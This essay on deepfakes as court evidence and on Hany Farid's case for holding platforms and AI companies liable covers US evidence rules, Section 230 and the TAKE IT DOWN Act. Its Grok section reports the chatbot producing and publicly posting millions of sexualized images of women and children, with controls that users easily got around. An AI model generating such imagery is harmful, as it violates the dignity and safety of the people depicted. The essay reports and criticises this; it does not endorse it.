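*Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026) describes how the Iowa Supreme Court took a similar view in *State v. Amyda*. A woman had received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. She recognized her bedroom, her clothing and the tattoo on the defendant's hand, but police never recovered the device that recorded it. The defense cited well-known deepfakes but offered no evidence that anyone had manipulated this video. The court held that the woman's detailed testimony was enough to admit the video, and upheld the conviction.

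Requiring evidence from anyone who claims a recording is fake keeps liars from benefiting from the claim alone. The requirement is harder on people who really have been framed by a deepfake, since experts cost money. But NCSC's *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts* warns that forensic examination of every disputed voicemail or screenshot could greatly slow the courts. Such examinations would also favor the side that can afford experts.

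### Voices as evidence

*AI-Generated Voice Evidence Poses Dangers in Court* (Wexler, Barrington and colleagues, 2025), which Farid co-wrote, uses the case of Gary Schildhorn to show what is wrong with the US rules for voice recordings. Schildhorn got a call from someone who sounded like his son, panicking and saying he had been in a car accident and was in jail. A supposed lawyer then told Schildhorn how to pay a $9,000 bond. Schildhorn was preparing the payment when his son called.

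Federal Rule of Evidence 901 requires a party to offer only enough evidence for a jury to be able to find that an item is genuine. The rule's examples of evidence that "satisfies" this requirement include the opinion of a witness who knows the speaker's voice. Schildhorn could have given that opinion sincerely and been wrong. Wexler and colleagues say the judge would arguably still have to admit the recording even if the other side had reliable forensic proof that it was fake.

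They would add the word "may", so that the listed examples are of evidence that may satisfy the requirement. The bar would stay low, but a judge could exclude a recording if there were compelling proof that it was fake. The change would apply to all evidence, not only evidence involving AI. Audrey Mitchell wrote in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* that Wexler had earlier criticized proposals for an amendment specific to generative AI.

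Their main evidence is the voice-clone experiment by Barrington and colleagues. Its listeners didn't know the speakers, so it doesn't show how often witnesses who know a voice are mistaken about it. But the proposal requires only that there be some cases in which the witness is mistaken and better evidence is available.

### The federal rules in late 2026

The judiciary's advisory committee on evidence has drafted a different remedy, Rule 901(c), which its chair describes in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026). Suppose a tenant offers a voicemail in which her landlord threatens her. If he produces enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that AI fabricated it, the tenant must convince the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. Testimony from a friend who recognizes the landlord's voice would ordinarily no longer be enough. The landlord would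 not trigger this requirement merely by calling the voicemail a deepfake.

The draft would thus solve the problem Farid and his co-authors identified, but it would do so by raising the standard of proof, which they had deliberately chosen not to change. Its note also addresses the liar's dividend. Judges can already exclude general demonstrations of how easy it is to make fakes, and the note cites a 2019 appeals ruling against a demonstration of faked text messages that had no connection to the case.

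The committee decided in May 2026 to keep this draft in reserve, mainly because courts had seen so few deepfake disputes. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake Evidence* (2026) reports that only 15 of 931 judges in a survey had faced one, though that number can't include fakes that nobody challenged. Riana Pfefferkorn, who argued in 2020 that courts already had the tools they needed, still thought so in June 2026, according to Starling Lab (2026). But three legal scholars, in the abstract that appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026), point out that the rules leave authenticity to judges and juries and tacitly assume that people can tell genuine media from synthetic well enough. Farid's perception experiments undermine that assumption.

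A separate draft, Rule 707, would apply when a party offers output that everyone agrees came from AI without calling an expert. The output would have to be as reliable as expert testimony. A deepfake detector's verdict would probably fall under the rule if the witness had only run the software. According to the committee's note, courts should usually reject a process that nobody can explain, unless an expert can show that it has a low error rate, for example through validation studies. Farid's analysis of shadow lines would meet that standard more easily than his neural networks because it is easier to explain.

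The committee published a first version of Rule 707 for comment in August 2025 and revised it in May 2026, but held it back so technology experts could examine it in the fall. By November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, amid worries about the burden on litigators and disagreement over how to define AI.

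## Who should answer for the harm: Farid's case to Congress and the public

Court rules only matter once somebody has used a deepfake or claimed that evidence is one. Farid also wants Congress to make the companies behind deepfakes pay for the damage, so that they have a reason to prevent it.

Farid was making versions of this case by autumn 2019. The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Investigations & Oversight Subcommittee Hearing* (2019) lists him as a witness on September 26, with Siwei Lyu, who also examined the Tomahawk video in 2026. Farid's statement, *Online Imposters and Disinformation*, compared a deadly rumor from 1475 with one that spread through WhatsApp in India in 2018.

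On October 16, Farid appeared before two House Energy and Commerce subcommittees. The subcommittees were considering whether to amend Section 230, the 1996 law that shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post, according to the News Media Alliance's *Congress Holds a Hearing on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act*. Farid attacked the platforms' record on abuse in *Fostering a Healthier Internet to Protect Consumers* (2019). In his written answers afterward, *Additional Questions for the Record* (2019), he asked for "modest changes" to the law.

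Farid testified to the same subcommittees again in June 2020, this time on disinformation about the coronavirus and racial injustice, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Joint Hearing on "A Country in Crisis"* (2020). In *Disinformation Online and a Country in Crisis* (2020), he urged Congress to worry less about which posts platforms delete and more about which ones their algorithms promote. In November 2024, he testified to a Senate Commerce subcommittee about AI-enabled fraud, and his proposals involved institutions ranging from university laboratories to credit card companies.

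His underlying argument barely changed in those five years. He said that companies could see the harm coming, that many different firms made it possible, and that they could afford to prevent much of it but wouldn't until neglect cost them more than prevention.

### Whether the harm was foreseeable

Farid told the senators that the harms of deepfakes were "neither unintended nor unexpected". The word "deepfake" comes from the Reddit username of a person who used the technology to make non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) in 2017. The technology was soon used for fraud too. In 2019, criminals used a synthetic voice to steal $243,000 from a British company, and in 2024 a finance worker in Hong Kong paid out $25 million after a video call with a deepfake of their chief financial officer.

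He blames researchers too, including some at Berkeley, his own university at the time. A team there built pix2pix, a GAN that changes how a picture looks, such as by turning a daytime scene into a night one. Somebody used the free code to make DeepNude, which turned photographs of clothed women into nudes. Farid said pix2pix's creators "could and should have foreseen" this. He wants peer reviewers to consider safety before publication, researchers to weigh the risks of releasing code, and universities to make engineering students take more ethics, history and philosophy. He also thinks there are some technologies researchers shouldn't build at all.

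The Berkeley team published pix2pix in late 2016, before the word "deepfake" existed, and DeepNude appeared about two and a half years later, in June 2019. Farid said it came "shortly after" pix2pix, which makes the example sound stronger than it is. A company that released an image generator without safeguards in 2022, when DeepNude was well known in the field, would be much harder to excuse.

Political disinformation is the weakest part of Farid's list of harms. In *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, Ching, Twomey and colleagues (2025) searched the literature up to April 2024 and found only 22 studies of how deepfakes affect people's beliefs, memories or behavior. The results did not settle whether deepfakes persuade people better than other kinds of lies, and many experiments did not make the comparison. Farid partly concedes the point in his own testimony. He noted that 28% of Americans believed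 in May 2020 that Bill Gates planned to use the pandemic to implant tracking microchips, and they believed it without any deepfake.

But his case for liability doesn't depend on deepfakes swinging elections. A sexual deepfake can humiliate someone even if every viewer knows it is fake, and thieves used a deepfake to steal money in Hong Kong.

### The companies in between

A single deepfake can involve several people and companies. In the case of the fake Biden call, the Cairo Review names Steven Kramer, a political consultant, and the telecommunications company Lingo Telecom, as well as the magician who made the recording with ElevenLabs. "Nudify" services, which undress people in photographs, also involve outside parties. According to USENIX, most of these sites pay commissions of up to 50% to people who bring in customers, and some let others build new sites with their software.

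Farid was asked at the Senate hearing who should face consequences, and he said it depended on the content. For CSAM, he would jail the perpetrator and the people responsible at the AI company and the host. He would not jail a 12-year-old who used a nudify app on a classmate, but he would go after whoever built and advertised the app, the card companies that took the payments, and the search engines that led the child to it.

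Parchomovsky (2026) points out that victims can rarely identify the creators of sexual deepfakes, who usually couldn't pay damages anyway. That is a practical reason to consider who else should answer for the harm.

Farid favors payment cut-offs because he says they brought about change when financial companies withdrew service from Pornhub over CSAM and NCII and from Backpage over sex trafficking. He also wants advertisers to refuse to appear beside such material. But a card company can ruin a lawful business without a trial. Farid's proposal limits this risk somewhat, since it covers only services that *primarily* host or produce illegal and harmful content, though people can disagree about what counts as "harmful". He called it "more fraught" to ask the same of cloud and network companies.

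### What prevention would cost

Farid's main evidence that companies could do more is the history of PhotoDNA. In 2003, Attorney General John Ashcroft asked technology executives to propose a way of removing CSAM from their networks. By Farid's account, they did nothing for five years, and he told the House that they had lacked the will. He then began working with Microsoft, and within a year they had deployed PhotoDNA to remove the material. In 2018, the program accounted for more than 95% of nearly 18 million reports to the US clearinghouse.

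That history is less helpful for deepfakes, since PhotoDNA can't recognize a newly made picture. To stop new deepfakes, a company needs something more like a Facebook AI system that told broccoli from marijuana with 91% accuracy. Farid contrasted that system with PhotoDNA, whose expected error rate he put at about one in 50 billion. At a billion uploads a day, PhotoDNA would make one mistake every 50 days, while the Facebook system would make 90 million a day.

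AI has since improved greatly, and by 2024 Farid wanted AI models to screen prompts and finished pictures. It is still unclear how well this works against determined users. A researcher told Lawfare that nudification continued after xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, announced new controls on its chatbot Grok, and that developers had no reliable way to prevent it.

YouTube is a better example of cheap prevention. Farid's team collected more than 8 million of its recommendations over 20 months, starting from popular news and information channels, and used software to estimate how many promoted conspiracy theories. Starting in April 2019, the share fell to a low of 3% in early June, then mostly stayed between 3% and 5%. Farid concluded that YouTube could reduce such recommendations by adjusting its algorithm. He admitted that averages don't show what a habitual viewer of conspiracy videos sees, and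 his figures don't measure how much revenue the change cost.

Farid's proposal that AI services check customers' identities would also put users' privacy at risk. Someone making a satirical picture of a politician would have to trust the company with their name, and hackers could steal it. Farid doesn't discuss this risk in his 2024 statement. In 2019, he answered a similar objection from Erica Portnoy of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, who had compared police access to encrypted messages to a camera in every living room. Farid replied that privacy in a living room isn't absolute either, because police can enter with a warrant. That is a reasonable answer on government access, but requiring a warrant wouldn't prevent hackers from stealing customers' names.

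He also proposed that phones compute a picture's hash before encrypting the picture, so that a service could look for known CSAM without reading the message. But whoever controls the list of hashes could use the same system to look for other pictures, such as banned political cartoons.

### Why he wants liability

In his 2019 testimony, Farid said platforms are good at removing copyrighted films, which the law requires them to remove on notice, and legal pornography, which scares off advertisers. He said YouTube made only limited efforts to protect children from predators on its service, and only after more than three advertising boycotts led by Disney. In 2024, he told the Senate that failing to rein in abuse is good for business and that "we have to make it bad for business."

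Farid's claim is true of many companies, but some have acted without a law requiring it. Microsoft helped build PhotoDNA voluntarily, and in September 2024 it announced that it was testing the StopNCII database to keep intimate images out of Bing's search results.

He would hold AI companies responsible for harms they "knew or should have known" would come from their products. This is close to the ordinary standard for negligence, under which a company can be at fault for ignoring an obvious danger even if it never meant to hurt anyone. (His own company could gain, since firms that fear lawsuits have more reason to buy detection software.)

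The technology industry usually replies that liability would stifle innovation. In his 2020 written answers to the House, *Additional Questions for the Record*, Farid agreed that some changes to Section 230 might do so, but not modest ones that hold companies responsible for poorly designed or managed services, as other industries already are. He didn't say which words of the law he would change, which a startup's lawyers would need to know to judge whether the change was modest.

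EFF's Corynne McSherry objected at the October 2019 hearing that fear of liability makes platforms remove lawful material they can't afford to check. She cited Craigslist's decision to close its personal ads. Farid called the argument "lazy" and said PhotoDNA had not led to the excessive removals that people had predicted.

I don't think that answers her.

PhotoDNA removes pictures that an analyst has already confirmed as illegal, whereas Craigslist was reacting to legal risk over a whole category of posts, most of them harmless. Farid also argued that moderation can't violate free speech because private companies may ban whatever they like. His argument holds when a company makes its own choice, but less clearly when Congress threatens the company with lawsuits.

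Farid thinks a patchwork of state laws can't regulate a borderless internet. He cited the EU's digital services law and the British and Australian online safety acts as models for the United States, and hoped allies could agree on common rules. His 2025 *PNAS Nexus* article, *Mitigating the harms of manipulated media*, again calls for "reasonable and proportional interventions" that leave room for creative uses.

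### Grok and Section 230

Farid told Scientific American that Section 230 "most likely" doesn't protect a company from lawsuits over what its own AI generates, because the company, not its users, made that content. The wording of the law supports him. It protects platforms from liability for information that comes from "another information content provider", and anyone who helps create the information, even "in part", counts as a provider. A company could reply that the user chose the photograph and typed the instructions, and that its software merely carried them out.

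An early ruling left the question open. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of a lawsuit proceed against Character.AI over the suicide of a 14-year-old who had been talking to one of its chatbots. The company had argued that the chatbot's output was protected speech and had not relied on Section 230.

Grok raises the question more directly because it both made sexualized pictures and posted them on X, Elon Musk's social network. Musk announced Grok's image-editing feature on Christmas Eve 2025, and users were soon asking it to strip women and children down to bikinis or less (Pfefferkorn, 2026, *There's One Easy Solution to the A.I. Porn Problem*). *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reported that Grok had publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate,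 a nonprofit, put the number of sexualized images at three million over 11 days, including images of children (AFP, 2026, *UK woman felt 'violated, assaulted' by deepfake Grok images*).

X first responded by warning that users who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to The News Minute's *Grok produces sexualized photos of women and minors for users on X*. It later restricted edits of real people in revealing clothing and, according to Futurism, said it would block such images in places where they were illegal. Farid told AFP that these were "half measures" and that people were easily getting around them. He thought Grok's popularity had contributed significantly to the surge in NCII. He had already criticized Grok's lack of guardrails in his 2024 testimony.

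On January 15, 2026, Ashley St. Clair, a political influencer and the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York. Baldocchi's *Defective by Design?* discusses her case as part of an emerging law of AI liability. Even if courts accept Farid's reading of Section 230, platforms would keep their protection when users post deepfakes made elsewhere, so he also wants Congress to change the law.

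### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

Congress has so far chosen a narrower remedy. President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on May 19, 2025, and platforms had a year to set up a removal process (Reddick, Rohol and Currier Stoffel, 2025, *Congress Passes Take It Down Act, Imposing New Burdens on Platforms*). The Act makes it a crime to publish NCII, whether real or AI-generated. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if a minor (Reason, *The TAKE IT DOWN Act's Good Intentions*). Once a victim submits a valid request, a platform has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. If it fails to comply, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can treat the failure as an unfair or deceptive practice (Ms. Magazine, *How the Take It Down Act Tackles Nonconsensual Deepfake Porn*).

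Farid and the law professors Mary Anne Franks and Danielle Citron worked on early versions of the law. He told Scientific American that it was "a pretty good law when it started" and "a terrible law on the way out".

Farid's first complaint is that the Act doesn't hold the makers of nudify apps accountable. In *Taking It Down Means Taking On a Thriving Industry of Sexualized Deepfakes*, McCord and Kelly (2025) likewise wrote that the next challenge is confronting these businesses. The Act also doesn't let victims sue, as Rosen (2025) notes, although some states, including New York, do.

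Farid also calls the 48-hour window "ridiculous", because on the internet "everything happens in the first 90 seconds". At its estimated rate of about 190 images a minute, Grok would have made some 547,000 more in 48 hours. But many victims have waited far longer than two days, and the deadline would have been a big improvement for them. Dorota Mani, whose 14-year-old daughter's classmates made sexual deepfakes of her, told the senators about a Texas family that spent eight months asking Snapchat to remove images. The removal took 24 hours once Senator Ted Cruz intervened.

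Mani supported the Act partly because lawsuits are expensive and some victims don't want a criminal case. A removal request lets them regain some control without either. Her daughter's school had also cited the lack of laws as a reason for taking so little action against the boys. In November 2024, Microsoft, the US clearinghouse for CSAM and the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, on whose board Farid sits, urged Congress to pass the bill.

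Farid's remaining complaint, that the Act has no penalty for false reports, has the widest support. Tech Policy Press' *A Victory for Survivors or Bittersweet News?* lists lawyers at the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative itself among those who warned that people could use the removal process to censor lawful material. EFF fears that satire and journalism will be removed because small platforms won't have time to verify claims. Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, calls the law "a weapon of mass censorship". The Regulatory Review's *The Promise and Limits of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026) describes the incentives as lopsided, because a platform risks FTC action if it removes an image late but has immunity if it removes a lawful one in good faith. It also suggests that Congress may have deliberately left out a way to contest removals, to spare victims further distress.

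EFF thinks 48 hours is too short, while Farid thinks it is too long. A shorter deadline would help victims but leave even less time to catch false reports, so penalizing false reports would become more important. Farid would rather avoid this tradeoff by going after the apps, hosts, app stores and payment companies, so that there are fewer images to remove.

The removal duty took effect only in May 2026. Most of these warnings came earlier, so they are forecasts based on the Act's wording. Testing them would require data on how quickly platforms respond to removal requests and how many are false.

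### Farid on AI in general

Farid told the Senate that he uses generative AI almost every day and couldn't recall another technology that had changed his work so much so quickly. Yet he told Scientific American that chatbots aren't intelligent. He calls them "token tumblers" because they turn text into numbered pieces and predict the next piece, and people then teach them which answers are good. He disagrees with both Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who fears human extinction, and Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist who dismisses the current wave as hype. His account of how chatbots work is roughly fair, though it leaves out training on problems whose answers software can check, and it is a poor guide to what the models can do. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem about the limits of computation that had been open since the late 1970s.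 Scott Aaronson (November 2026) describes them in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Both proofs come in versions that software can check. Someone could define intelligence in a way that excludes this work, but few people would have expected it from what Farid called "a sophisticated auto-complete". He gave that interview months before the proofs appeared.
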